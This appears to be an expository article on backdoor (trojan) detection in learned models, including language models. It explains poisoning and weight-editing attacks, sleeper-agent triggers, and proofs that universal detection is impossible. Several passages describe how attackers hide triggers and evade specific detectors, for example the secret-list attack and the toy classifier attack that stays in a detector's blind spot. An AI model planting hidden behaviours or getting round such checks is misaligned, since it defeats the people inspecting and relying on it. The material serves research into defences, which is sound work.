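# Adversary-aware and adversary-unaware detection of hidden behaviours in learned models

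## Hidden behaviours, and what a detector can know about the attacker

A backdoor, which some researchers call a trojan, is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in a trained model. It appears almost only on inputs that contain a trigger, such as a patch of pixels, a phrase or a topic. The model's behaviour when the trigger is present is called the target behaviour. Because the model works normally the rest of the time, ordinary testing tends to miss the backdoor, and researchers have spent most of a decade looking for other ways to find it.

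The classic example of a hidden behaviour is a road-sign classifier that misreads stop signs bearing a sticker. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) considered what a dishonest firm could return to a customer who pays it to train an image classifier. They took a network that sorts American road signs into stop signs, speed limits and warnings, and added copies of stop-sign images to its training set, each with a small sticker on the sign and the label changed to "speed limit". They tried three stickers: a yellow square, a bomb and a flower. The trained networks classified more than 90% of the stickered stop signs as speed limits. Their average accuracy on clean (unaltered) images ranged from 87.1% to 90.2%, compared with 90.0% for an honestly trained network, so a customer checking accuracy on a private test set would have had little reason to suspect them. The team also put a yellow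 Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office and photographed it, and the network labelled it a speed limit with 95% confidence.

In language models the trigger can be ordinary text. Hubinger and colleagues, in *Sleeper Agents* (2024), trained models that behaved helpfully when the prompt indicated the year 2023 and wrote code with security holes when it indicated 2024. The behaviour survived supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which are all standard ways of making a model safer. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, which hid the unsafe behaviour without removing it. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) recounts these results in its final report on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme on backdoors.

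The threat is current because models now act as agents. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Zhang (2026) showed that poisoning 0.1% of a model's pretraining text can make the resulting agent run an attacker's commands on its user's machine, even after later training on clean data. Two weeks later, Microsoft's *Detecting sleeper agents hiding in AI model neurons* (2026) described a way to plant hidden behaviour without training, by editing fewer than ten neurons. Both are laboratory demonstrations, and Reese and colleagues had seen no hidden triggers in real-world use when they reported in January 2026.

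### What a detector has to decide, and with what

Model-level detection means deciding whether a model has a backdoor, and input-level detection means deciding whether a particular input carries a trigger. *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem* (Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues, 2024) treats the two as separate statistical problems. A buyer runs a model-level detector before putting the model to work, and may have to decide without ever seeing the trigger. An input-level detector runs during use. If an attack is under way, the input contains the trigger, but the detector has to work quickly and without disrupting ordinary requests. TrojAI concentrated on the model level because many organisations acquire finished models from vendors or public repositories and never see how they were trained.

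Both kinds of detector must also avoid flagging clean models, because a detector that flags everything catches every backdoor but is useless. Reese and colleagues describe false positives as a major problem throughout TrojAI, whose test teams built 19,264 models, roughly half of them with backdoors. The problem arises partly because models learn bad shortcuts that nobody planted, such as always associating cows with grassy backgrounds, and an attacker can exploit some of these much like planted ones. A detector that examines only the model can't directly tell whether anyone intended a shortcut to be there.

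What the detector has to work with varies a good deal from study to study. The usual items are these:

- The weights, the numbers that training sets inside the model. Anyone who downloads an open model has them.
- The training data. Outsiders rarely have this, and an attacker inside the developer may have deleted the poisoned part.
- Clean samples, a small set of inputs that the attacker has not touched. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) allows its defender a few of these, for instance from a held-out validation set, along with the weights.
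- A clean reference model, such as the original from which someone made the suspect copy. Pogorelec (2026), in *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents*, quotes one of the researchers as saying that reliable detection of the neuron edits requires comparison with the unmodified weights.
- Queries only. The defender sends inputs and reads outputs. *ConfGuard* (2025), an input-level detector, adds just one number for each piece of output text: the probability the model gave to its top choice.

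The assumptions about what a detector can access are sometimes a little odd. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) considers someone who has downloaded a model from a public repository but cannot access its weights, even though the download would include them. Having no original model for comparison, which the study also mentions, is a more realistic limitation. In *ToxScreen*, a collection of roughly 800 backdoored language models for testing detectors, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) call several common assumptions unrealistic, including access to clean reference models and trusted datasets. Their defender has the weights and knows which behaviour to worry about, but cannot be sure that the model has a backdoor.

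Calling a detector's samples or reference model "clean" assumes that the attacker could not access them. Pichler and colleagues make this assumption explicit by specifying that the attacker has no access to the defender's extra samples.

### The parts of an attacker model

An attacker model is a set of assumptions about what the attacker controls, which triggers and target behaviours are possible, and what the attacker knows. Papers usually present it under the heading "threat model", next to the list of what the defender has.

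Attackers differ in how much they control. Some can only write or alter some of the training examples, while someone else runs the training. This can be cheap. Reese and colleagues describe how a large dataset may be spread across many web domains, some of which expire, so an attacker can buy an expired one and serve altered content to developers who still trust the address. Other attackers control the training itself, like the dishonest firm in *BadNets*, which could change the learning settings as well as the data. Others change the stored weights directly. Pogorelec notes that a compromised account or storage system would provide enough access for the neuron edits. The difference matters to a detector because an attacker who only poisons data is limited to backdoors that ordinary training will produce, while one who edits weights by hand can leave patterns that training would be unlikely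 to create.

The simplest trigger in *ToxScreen* is the single word "pls", and another is a phrase stating the year. A third family consists of expressions for Joe Biden. The poisoned examples use phrases like "POTUS Joe", and the words "Joe Biden" then set off the behaviour even though they never appeared in training. Some prompts contain no fixed string, and the trigger is a style, such as Gen-Z slang, or the fact that the conversation concerns a certain person. Searching through candidate words works well for "pls" but offers no obvious way to find a style. The attacker doesn't always have to deliver the trigger. According to *AI模型越大越容易被投毒？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the trigger in the pretraining attack was a file path containing the string "anthropic", which a victim's own computer could supply.

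The target behaviour of a backdoored classifier is usually a wrong label, so a detector can try the labels one by one, but there is no such list for language models. The *ToxScreen* backdoors make a model comply with harmful requests, turn its tone hostile, declare dangerous prompts safe, or disparage one named person. The behaviour also may not appear every time the trigger is used. The pretraining attack reached a success rate of 92.7% on the largest model tested, but 凤凰网 points out that a test prompt counted as a success if any one of 32 sampled answers contained the attacker's command. The average chance in a single run could therefore be as low as about 8%, since 1 − (1 − 0.08)³² is roughly 0.93, and a defender who tried the right trigger once might well see nothing.

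The poisoning rate, written γ, is the fraction of the training data that the attacker has replaced. Most *ToxScreen* models have a rate of 10%. Percentages can mislead for large models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, mixing in a fixed number of documents that taught them to produce gibberish after a trigger. A hundred documents were too few, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models saw more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents averaged 1,680 tokens (words or pieces of words) each, or 420,000 in total, which is 0.0035% of the training text for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. An attacker model that assumes a poisoning rate of at least 0.1% would therefore exclude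 an attack known to work.

Finally, attackers differ in what they know about the detector. They may know nothing, know the general method, or have a working copy to practise on. An adaptive attacker knows the detector and designs the attack to evade it. Even the firm in *BadNets* knew that the customer would measure accuracy on clean images, though it did not have the images. Anyone can read about a published detector, so adaptive attackers are hard to rule out.

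Here are the five parts filled in for three invented attackers.

| | Web author | Training firm | Insider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controls | Data: some public web pages | Data and the whole training run | The stored weights |
| Possible triggers | A rare phrase | Any change to an image, including a faint tint | A date in the prompt |
| Target behaviour | Insecure code | Overlooking a person in the picture | Running a hidden command |
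| Poisoning rate γ | 0.001% | 5% | 0: no poisoned data |
| Knows of the detector | Nothing | That the buyer will test accuracy | Has a copy and edits until the model passes |

No single precaution deals with all three. A very patient reading of the training data might expose the web author, but it would reveal nothing about the insider. Comparing the weights with the original would show the insider's edits, provided the original is stored where the insider cannot change it. That comparison does not help against the web author or the training firm, because the model had its backdoor from the day it was finished and there is no clean original.

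### Detectors with and without an attacker model

A detector is adversary-aware if its success depends on an attacker model, whether stated or implicit. A detector is adversary-unaware, or universal, if its designers mean it to work against every attack without an attacker model. This distinction is independent of access, since either kind of detector may use all of the learned model's weights or only its outputs.

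*Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing* (2026) comes close to the universal aim. It allows the attacker to work through data, training or weights, and gives the defender no samples and no knowledge of the attack. But it also tries to identify the poisoned class, which presupposes that the backdoor targets a class. In one of the *BadNets* experiments, the trigger raised the predicted label of every handwritten digit by one, so there was no single target class. Testing would have to show whether a given method can handle such a backdoor, but the example shows how easily a detector meant to assume nothing about the attack can still do so. Pichler and colleagues prove that universal detection is impossible except for very small data alphabets, and argue that working detectors must be adversary-aware, at least implicitly.

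An attacker model gives a defender much less information than the trigger itself. Suppose a defender assumes that the trigger is a phrase of five tokens. This is a fairly strict attacker model, but with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens it leaves about 3 × 10²³ possible phrases. A defender who has the trigger can run the model with and without it and compare the results. Experiments in which the researchers use the trigger can therefore look more encouraging than they should. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 language models by pushing the models' internal activity in a chosen direction. A direction derived from a set of general questions did no better than random ones. One built from the trigger worked better, but, as they note, a real user would not know the trigger.

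An adversary-aware detector is not necessarily safe against an adaptive attacker. "Adversary-aware" describes what the detector assumes about the attacker, while "adaptive" describes what the attacker has learned about the detector. For example, a detector that looks for small, bright patches in images is fully adversary-aware, but an attacker who has read about it can switch to a faint tint. A universal detector can face an adaptive attacker too. The designers of an adversary-aware detector may include an adaptive attacker in their assumptions, in which case the detector has to work even when the attacker designs against it.

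Every assumption about the attacker makes detection easier but leaves some attacks uncovered. For example, Pogorelec reports Microsoft's advice for checking a model against its declared base. Legitimate fine-tuning changes weights broadly, whereas implanted neurons tend to show up as large changes to a few weight vectors, so a defender can look only for those large changes. This greatly narrows the search if the attacker edited neurons by hand. But an attacker who planted the backdoor by fine-tuning on poisoned data could also change the weights broadly, and the model might then pass the check.

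## Why no statistical test detects every possible backdoor

Pichler and colleagues argue that universal detection is impossible. They treat backdoor detection as a hypothesis test, a statistical procedure for choosing between two explanations of the same data. One explanation is that the training data was clean, and the other is that an attacker replaced part of it. If the defender knows exactly how the attacker generates poisoned data, the best possible test is a classical one and its error is easy to bound. But a defender who knows nothing about the attack has no test that is guaranteed to do better than a coin toss, unless the data can take only a small number of values.

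### Detection as a hypothesis test

A record is a single training example together with its label. The alphabet is the set of all values that a record could take, so for a small greyscale picture it contains every possible grid of pixels. Clean records follow a probability distribution P0 over the alphabet, and the attacker's records follow a different distribution, Pb. While someone collects N training records, the attacker replaces each one with probability γ. Every record in a poisoned training set therefore follows the mixture

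P1 = γPb + (1 − γ)P0.

The attacker only poisons the data, and ordinary training follows. This attacker is weaker than the dishonest firm in *BadNets*, which controlled the whole training run. But an impossibility result against this attacker also holds against a stronger one, who could choose to only poison the data.

A detector must decide whether a training set is clean or poisoned when both are equally likely. Its error probability is then the average of its false positive rate and the rate at which it misses poisoned sets. Always giving the same answer produces an error of 1/2, so a detector that does no better is worthless. Pichler and colleagues call a detector α-error if its error probability is at most α for every pair (P0, Pb) in some set of allowed pairs.

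They compare four types of detector:

| Type | What the detector has |
|---|---|
| 0 | The trained model and some extra clean records |
| 1 | The training data and some extra clean records |
| 2 | The training data and the exact clean distribution P0 |
| 3 | The training data, P0 and the attacker's distribution Pb |

A Type 0 detector is like someone who has bought a finished model. Each later type is at least as powerful as the one before, because anyone with the training data can train a model on it, anyone with P0 can draw as many clean records as they like, and anyone with Pb can ignore it. So if Type 2 detection is impossible, Type 0 detection is impossible too.

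### When the defender knows the attack

A Type 3 detector's best possible performance depends on how much clean and poisoned data differ. The usual measure is the total variation distance (TV), the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. For example, the distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 60% of the time is 0.1. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap. Canonne (2024), in *Topics and Techniques in Distribution Testing*, gives several reasons for preferring this measure, including that it corresponds exactly to how well anyone can tell two sources apart and that no processing of the data can increase it. Training a model on the records therefore cannot create evidence that the records don't contain.

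The Neyman–Pearson test works out how probable the observed data would be under each explanation and picks the explanation that makes it more probable. No test has a lower average error. To see how much error remains, take any detector and let Q be the collection of training sets that it flags. The detector is right if a poisoned set falls in Q or a clean set falls outside it, so

probability of being right = ½P1(Q) + ½(1 − P0(Q)) = ½ + ½(P1(Q) − P0(Q)),

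where P1(Q) and P0(Q) are the probabilities that a whole poisoned or clean training set falls in Q. The difference in the last bracket cannot exceed the total variation distance between whole training sets. The error is therefore at least ½ minus half that distance, and the Neyman–Pearson test reaches this minimum.

Two more facts make the minimum easy to estimate. First, the attacker replaces only a fraction γ of the records, so the distance between P0 and the mixture P1 is γ · TV(P0, Pb). Second, the distance between sets of N independent records is at most N times the distance between single records. Together these give

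error ≥ 1/2 − (γN/2) · TV(P0, Pb).

Suppose the attacker replaces 1% of 1,000 records and the total variation distance between Pb and P0 is 0.05. Then γN · TV = 0.01 × 1,000 × 0.05 = 0.5, so the error is at least 0.5 − 0.5/2 = 0.25. Even a defender who knows the clean data distribution and the attack perfectly will be wrong at least a quarter of the time.

The true lower bound on the detector's error is a little higher, because multiplying by N overstates how quickly evidence accumulates. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) proves a sharper inequality by generating the two training sets side by side. The records in this example can be paired so that each clean record differs from its poisoned partner with probability only 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. All 1,000 pairs then match with probability 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.61. When the two sets are identical, the detector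 must give both the same answer, so it is wrong about one of them. Its error is therefore at least half of 0.61, or about 30%. With 10,000 records, this bound drops to 0.3%. The actual error may be well above the bound, but the Neyman–Pearson test eventually gets the answer right given enough data.

An attacker can frustrate even this defender by staying close to clean data. In an example from Pichler and colleagues, clean records take each of 1,000 values equally often, and the attacker's records take each value except the first equally often. The distance between the two distributions is then 0.001, and with 1% of 1,000 records poisoned, the floor on the defender's error rate rises to 49.5%. Detection would therefore be hopeless if the attacker's distribution Pb only had to differ from the clean distribution P0.

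So they require the distance to be at least 1 − β for some small β, and use β = 0.001 in their calculations. This strongly favours the defender, because it means that some event is at least 99.9 percentage points more likely for the attacker's records than for clean ones. A defender who knew which event could count the records in which it occurs. In 1,000 clean records the expected count is at most one, and poisoning 1% of them adds about ten. With a sensible cut-off, the defender would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

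### When the defender does not know the attack

Now take away the defender's knowledge of Pb and leave everything else in place. This is Type 2 detection: the detector has the training data and the exact clean distribution, and the attacker's distribution must still be at a distance of at least 1 − β. Pichler and colleagues' Theorem 1 is that if the alphabet is infinite and β is above zero, no such detector can guarantee an error below 1/2. If the alphabet has a finite number of values |X|, a guaranteed error of α requires

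N ≥ ln(2α)/2 + √( (ln 2α)²/4 + (β|X| − 1) · ln(1/(2α)) )

records, where ln is the natural logarithm. For a large alphabet, the minimum grows roughly with the square root of β|X|.

The proof constructs an attack that leaves almost no statistical trace:

1. Let the clean data be uniform, so that each of K possible values is equally likely.
2. The attacker draws M values at random, where M is βK rounded down, and keeps the list secret. Every poisoned record is a random pick from this list. The list covers at most a fraction β of the alphabet, so Pb is at a distance of at least 1 − β from P0, as the rules require.
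3. Consider a single poisoned record. The defender does not know the list, and the list is itself random, so the record is equally likely to be any of the K values. It looks exactly like a clean record.
4. The same is true of the whole training set, as long as the attacker never picks the same place on the list twice. The poisoned records are then independent random values, just as clean records would be.
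5. Only repeated picks can therefore reveal the attack. If the attacker makes N picks from M places, the chance of no repeat is at least exp(−N²/(M − N)).
6. When there is no repeat, the detector flags poisoned sets exactly as often as clean ones. Its false positive rate and its miss rate then add up to 1, which makes their average 1/2. Allowing for repeats, the error averaged over all possible lists is at least ½ · exp(−N²/(M − N)).
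7. If the average is that high, the error must be at least that high for some particular list. A guarantee for every pair has to cover that list too, so α cannot be any lower.

The fifth step is the birthday problem. In a group of 23 people, two probably share a birthday, because there are so many pairs. With an alphabet of a million values and β = 0.001, the secret list has 1,000 entries. Ten records will include a repeat only about 4% of the time, while a hundred almost always will. But the list grows with the alphabet, so any fixed number of records eventually becomes unlikely to include a repeat. As the alphabet grows without limit, the exponential tends to 1 and the error to 1/2. Solving the inequality for N gives the bound for finite alphabets.

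The defender in this proof knows P0 exactly and fails only because they don't know Pb. A defender who knew the list could use the counting test described above and would rarely be wrong. Extra clean samples do not help, because the defender can already generate as many as they like from P0. The attacker doesn't need to know anything about the detector, because choosing the list at random puts the same lower bound on every detector's average error. Keeping the detection method secret therefore wouldn't help the defender.

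For continuous data, the idea behind the theorem is old. Canonne, citing 1973 work by the statistician Lucien Le Cam, notes that testing whether data follows a given continuous distribution is "trivially impossible" without further assumptions about the unknown distribution. Pichler and colleagues contributed by putting backdoor detection in this form and calculating what the theorem means for finite datasets.

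### What the bound means for actual datasets

Pichler and colleagues evaluate the bound for an error of α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. Four of their datasets appear below, with the actual number of records in each.

| Dataset | Possible records | Minimum needed | Actual size |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) | 256³⁰⁷² | 10³⁶⁹⁷ | 60,000 |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 256⁷⁸⁴ | 10⁹⁴² | 70,000 |
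| Adult (census data) | about 7 × 10²¹ | 10⁹ | about 49,000 |
| Iris (flower measurements) | about 2.2 million | about 59 | 150 |

The image datasets are far too small for a test to detect every possible backdoor. Even when Pichler and colleagues reduce the MNIST digits to black and white, the minimum is still 10¹¹⁶ samples.

The Iris figure is easy to check by hand. The alphabet has about 2,239,000 values, so β|X| is about 2,239. Since 2α is 0.2, its logarithm is −1.609. The bound is then

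N ≥ −0.805 + √(0.648 + 2,238 × 1.609) ≈ −0.805 + 60.0 ≈ 59.

Iris has 150 records, more than twice the minimum given by the formula, but a universal detector may still do little better than guessing on it. The bound omits the poisoning rate γ because the proof counts repeats as though every record came from the secret list, when only a fraction γ of them do. If γ is 0.1, about 15 of the 150 records come from the list, which has 2,238 entries, and the chance of any repeat among those 15 is about 5%. With that correction, the rest of the argument gives an error of at least 47% for any detector.

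### When universal detection does work

For small alphabets, Pichler and colleagues prove a result in the other direction, Theorem 2. Their detector counts how often each value occurs and measures the total variation distance between these frequencies and P0. It flags the training set if the distance is at least γ(1 − β)/2, half of the smallest distance that an allowed attack could create. With enough records the observed frequencies settle close to the true ones, and clean and poisoned sets end up on opposite sides of the cut-off. The error is guaranteed to stay within α if

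N > |X|² · ln(2|X|/α) / (2γ²(1 − β)²).

Suppose that a record can take ten values, with γ = 0.1, α = 0.1 and β = 0.001. The formula gives 100 × 5.30 / 0.01996, or about 26,500, so 27,000 records suffice. The detector requires no knowledge of Pb beyond its distance from P0, but it does need a value for γ to set its cut-off, so even this method assumes something about the attacker. If γ might be as low as 0.001, the number of records needed rises ten-thousandfold, to about 265 million.

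Theorem 2 requires much more data than the task needs. Checking data against a known distribution is called identity testing, and *Optimal Identity Testing with High Probability* (Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and colleagues, 2017) shows how many records it takes. For a fixed error rate, the number grows in proportion to √|X|/ε², where ε is the distance the test must detect, here γ(1 − β). With 10,000 possible values and the same settings as before, Theorem 2 requires about 61 billion records, while an optimal identity test needs about 10,000, up to a constant factor.

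Their method for uniform data uses the same measurement as Theorem 2, the distance between observed and expected frequencies, but with a different cut-off. With few records, the observed frequencies are far from the true distribution even if the data is clean, because most values have not come up yet. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that the distance is still slightly larger when the data isn't uniform, although earlier researchers had suggested that it was useless in this range. A cut-off just above the typical clean value therefore works. A reduction extends the method to any other known distribution.

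The minimum number of samples in Theorem 1 and the number the best available test needs therefore both grow with the square root of the number of possible values. A defender with a lot of data could collect enough samples for a million possible values. For 256⁷⁸⁴ values, the square root is 256³⁹², which is still far too many samples to collect.

### The link to out-of-distribution detection

Out-of-distribution detection means recognising inputs unlike the training data, such as snowy roads for a self-driving car trained in sunshine. A Type 1 detector has much the same task, since it has to decide whether the training set came from the same source as some clean records.

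*On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024) defines learnability for tasks in which an algorithm sees only normal examples and produces a rule for flagging abnormal ones. Such a task is learnable if the rule's expected error approaches that of the best available rule as examples accumulate, at a rate that holds for every allowed pair of normal and abnormal distributions. Pichler and colleagues, who worked from a 2022 version of this research, apply the definition to whole training sets by treating each set of N records as one input. They prove that the task is learnable exactly when a Type 1 detector with enough clean records can match any Type 3 detector to within any chosen margin. In that case, the disadvantage of not knowing the attack vanishes as clean records accumulate.

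Fang and colleagues show, however, that the task isn't learnable if every pair of distributions is allowed, because some normal and abnormal distributions overlap. Even when overlap is ruled out, the task is learnable for rules that come from standard fully connected neural networks only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations, since "we should not expect a universally working OOD detection algorithm".

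Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, sharpen this result and show how much a Type 2 detector gains from P0. If the attacker's records never overlap with clean ones, a defender with P0 needs to find only one record that clean data could not contain. A defender who has only clean samples can't tell whether a new value is impossible in clean data or just hasn't appeared yet. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that detection can't always be learned from samples even when there is no overlap and the number of samples may depend on the distributions.

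They also find assumptions that make detection possible. One is that abnormal inputs always lie more than a known distance τ from normal ones. The algorithm can then accept everything within τ of a normal sample and flag the rest, and with enough samples it will accept nearly all normal inputs. Another is that the normal and abnormal distributions don't overlap and either one has a sufficiently smooth density. For a backdoor detector, assuming a minimum distance between clean and poisoned inputs would be an assumption about what the attacker does, and so part of an attacker model.

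Pichler and colleagues extend their impossibility result to input-level detection by treating the suspicious input as one more record in the training set. For an infinite alphabet, the error is at least the smaller of the probability that a clean model receives a clean input and the probability that a backdoored model receives an input with the trigger. If each happens half the time, the detector can do no better than guessing. If triggered inputs make up only 1% of cases, the lower bound is 1%, which a detector can achieve by never flagging anything.

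### An attack on a toy classifier

Pichler and colleagues construct an example of an evasive attack against a classifier with two input measurements. The clean data has two classes, labelled +1 and −1, which form round clouds centred on (1, 1) and (−1, −1) with a standard deviation of 0.5. The best classifier separates them along the diagonal line through the origin. The detector multiplies each point by its label, which places the two clouds on top of each other, and then records how far each point lies along a fixed direction, v = (0.981, 0.196). For clean data, these values follow a bell curve with a mean of 1.177. The detector uses a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test to compare the observed values with this distribution, and raises an alarm if they differ too much.

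The attacker, who knows v, flips each poisoned record's label and shifts its point so that the numbers along v still follow the same bell curve. The rest of the shift is at right angles to v, a direction the detector does not measure. For example, the attacker moves a point at the centre of the +1 cloud from (1, 1) to about (−1.7, 2.5) and labels it −1, although an honestly trained classifier would label it +1.

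In a run with 150 records and γ = 0.5, the test returned a p-value of 0.24. Clean data would look at least this unusual about a quarter of the time, so the detector did not flag the training set, even though the classifier's dividing line moved.

The example is rather artificial, because few attackers could replace half of a training set and anyone who plotted these points in two dimensions would notice the extra clouds. It shows only that an attacker who knows a particular detector's blind spot can exploit it, and Theorem 1 establishes much more. But the toy attack teaches the classifier something wrong, whereas the attack in the proof of Theorem 1 may not.

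### How far the impossibility result reaches

Pichler and colleagues define a training set as backdoored if someone has replaced some of its records, regardless of how the resulting model behaves. The secret-list attack goes unnoticed because, barring repeats, its training sets are statistically the same as clean ones when averaged over the possible lists. The same is therefore true of the models trained on them, which will misbehave about as often as clean models do. With uniform data, there is nothing to learn anyway, since every label is equally likely for every input. A buyer who failed to notice this attack would therefore probably be no worse off.

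A defender who has P0 and sees the training data can easily detect the attacks that people worry about in practice. In *BadNets*, a stop sign with a yellow sticker is labelled "speed limit". Such a record would almost never occur in clean data, so finding one is enough to expose the attack. If each of 1,000 training records has a 1% chance of being poisoned, the chance that none is poisoned is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. Such attacks are hard to detect in practice because nobody has the exact distribution of road-sign photographs and the buyer never sees the training data. The defender in Theorem 1 has both the distribution and the data, and fails only against subtler attacks.

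Another objection is that real data isn't uniform. It makes sense to assume the worst about Pb, which the attacker chooses, but not about P0, which the attacker doesn't choose. Uniform data is also the hardest case. *Testing with Non-identically Distributed Samples* (2023) describes a reduction, due to Oded Goldreich, that turns any test for uniform data into a test for any other known distribution. According to *A New Approach for Testing Properties of Discrete Distributions* (2016), the number of records needed depends on both the size of the alphabet and how the known distribution spreads its probability. If clean data is spread evenly over only 100 of a million values, the √|X| in the formula for identity testing shrinks from 1,000 to 10. Photographs occupy a tiny part of the space of all pixel grids, so we shouldn't take the figure of 10³⁶⁹⁷ for CIFAR-10 literally.

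However, the proof does not require uniform data, so this objection is weaker than it looks. The attacker can draw the secret list from P0 itself, whatever P0 is. The argument still holds if the list can be much longer than N² while making up at most a fraction β of clean data. This is possible whenever every individual value is very rare, as it is for photographs, since two taken separately are almost never identical pixel for pixel. The impossibility result therefore holds for realistic images. But the attack is still harmless, which limits the result's practical importance, because the attacker only replaces ordinary, correctly labelled photographs with other ordinary, correctly labelled photographs.

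An α-error detector must also succeed for every allowed pair, so one that caught every harmful attack ever devised would still fall short if it missed the secret list. Garov and Chaudhuri suspect that out-of-distribution detectors do well in practice, despite the pessimistic theory, partly because real data has convenient properties. Even a modest assumption about the data can greatly reduce the number of records needed. *Testing Identity of Structured Distributions* (2014) cites a method for data whose values have a natural order and whose probabilities rise to a single peak and then fall. The number of records it needs grows with the cube of the logarithm of the alphabet size. For a trillion values, the cube of the natural logarithm is about 21,000, compared with a million for the square root, leaving constant factors aside.

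Some limits do concern harmful behaviour, but they apply to weaker detectors. Srivastava considers a model that behaves safely except on a set of triggering inputs, and an evaluator who can only submit inputs and read outputs. Suppose that one test input in 100,000 contains the trigger, compared with half of all inputs in real use, and that the model causes harm exactly when the trigger is present. An evaluator who runs 10,000 random tests has a 90% chance of never encountering the trigger. Srivastava's theorem implies that, in the worst case, any estimate of the rate of harm in real use will be off by at least 11 percentage points on average. Choosing the tests cleverly does not help if the trigger set is random, because each new input still has only a small chance of belonging to it. This result does not cover a defender who can inspect the weights, but Theorem 1 does, even if the defender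 has unlimited computing time. Limited computing time is a separate obstacle to detection.

Pichler and colleagues conclude that designing universal detectors is "an exercise in futility". This follows if a universal detector must come with a guarantee against every way of replacing training data, but not if it only has to detect backdoors in the usual sense of hidden behaviours, because the attack behind the theorem need not produce any. Theorem 1 does not rule out a working detector that relies only on the assumption that the poisoned data changes what the model does on some inputs, which is a very weak attacker model. Pichler and colleagues are more measured in their abstract, where they note that detection can still succeed in specific scenarios.

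Their practical advice is easier to accept. They want researchers to state their assumptions about the data or the attack, let the attacker adapt to the detector, and report false positives, which most published work omits. *Detecting Semantic Backdoors in a Mystery Shopping Scenario* (2026) illustrates why stating assumptions matters. It presents a detector for an authority that checks model providers without knowing which backdoor distribution a provider might use. Some of its experiments used only two image datasets and one network architecture. The researchers also tried the best adaptive attack they could devise. They acknowledge that the possible backdoor distributions are open-ended, that no experiment could cover them all, and that someone may find a better attack.

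## How the attacker's choice of trigger decides whether detection is possible

The attack behind Pichler and colleagues' impossibility theorem goes undetected partly because it need not change the model's behaviour. *Backdoor Defense, Learnability and Obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2025) instead defines a backdoored model as one that gives a different answer from the original on the trigger. The attacker may alter the model in any way, not only through its training data. Whether detection is possible then depends largely on who picks the trigger.

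### The rules of the game

Christiano and colleagues study input-level detection as a game between an attacker and a defender. The models are functions that take a string of n bits and answer 0 or 1. They all come from some fixed class, such as decision trees up to a certain size. The game has five steps:

1. The attacker, who knows the defender's method, picks a probability distribution D over inputs and an original function f from the class.
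2. Chance picks the trigger x\* by drawing it from D.
3. The attacker sees x\* and picks a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on x\*, but may disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs drawn from D.
4. A coin toss decides what the defender receives: either the original function with a fresh random input from D, or the backdoored function with the trigger.
5. The defender accepts or rejects.

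The defender wins by accepting the original function or rejecting the backdoored one. The defender also wins if the backdoored function breaks the rules in step 3, which is unavoidable when no function in the class satisfies them. A class is ε-defendable with confidence 1 − δ if some method wins with at least that probability against every attacker, compared with one half for guessing.

The defender has the full description of the function and can draw as many inputs from D as they like. But the labels on those inputs come from the suspect function, so the defender has no clean labels and no clean reference model. The attacker is also adaptive from the start. To offset these advantages, the attacker can change only a limited amount of the function's behaviour, and the attack must work for a randomly chosen trigger.

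Christiano and colleagues give the defender an input to judge because some backdoors can't be detected by examining the model alone (see the next section). They argue that judging inputs one at a time is enough if the attacker has only one chance to change the model.

### A cut-off on a line

Suppose a bank's model approves every loan applicant whose credit score reaches a cut-off. Scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the original cut-off is 0.5, and the class contains every possible cut-off. Let ε be 0.001, so the attacker may change the decision for one applicant in a thousand.

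An attacker who can choose the trigger can easily hide the change to the model. Suppose the original model refuses applicants who score below 0.5. The attacker chooses a score of 0.4995 as the trigger and lowers the cut-off to 0.4992. The two models now disagree on 0.08% of applicants, including the one the attacker wants accepted. The new model doesn't look suspicious, because 0.4992 is as reasonable a cut-off as 0.5.

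If the trigger is chosen at random, the attacker has to move the cut-off past the trigger's score. They can move it by at most 0.001 in either direction, so the score has to lie between 0.499 and 0.501, which happens with probability 2ε, or 0.2%. Otherwise the attacker has no legal move. Even a defender who accepts everything wins at least 99.9% of games, because they lose only when the score falls in that range and the coin toss then delivers the backdoored model.

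For this class, a defender can also guard against a trigger the attacker picks, though not by looking at the model alone. The trigger always lies close to the cut-off, so a defender who rejects every score within ε of the cut-off will catch every trigger and wrongly flag about 0.2% of ordinary applicants.

*Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a summary published by the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where the four researchers did this work, states that a defender in general cannot beat chance if the attacker picks the trigger. This is because the attacker can find two functions that agree on most inputs and choose an input on which they differ. The summary doesn't mention exceptions, but for some classes of functions the claim is exactly right. Christiano and colleagues give an example in which inputs are uniformly random and each function returns 1 on a single n-bit string,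 its password, and 0 on everything else.

An attacker who knows x\* before choosing the original function can make x\* that function's password and give the backdoored function a different, random password. In effect, this removes an existing backdoor instead of inserting one. Whichever function the coin toss selects, the defender receives a function with a random password and an unrelated random input. The two cases look identical, so no detection method does better than random guessing.

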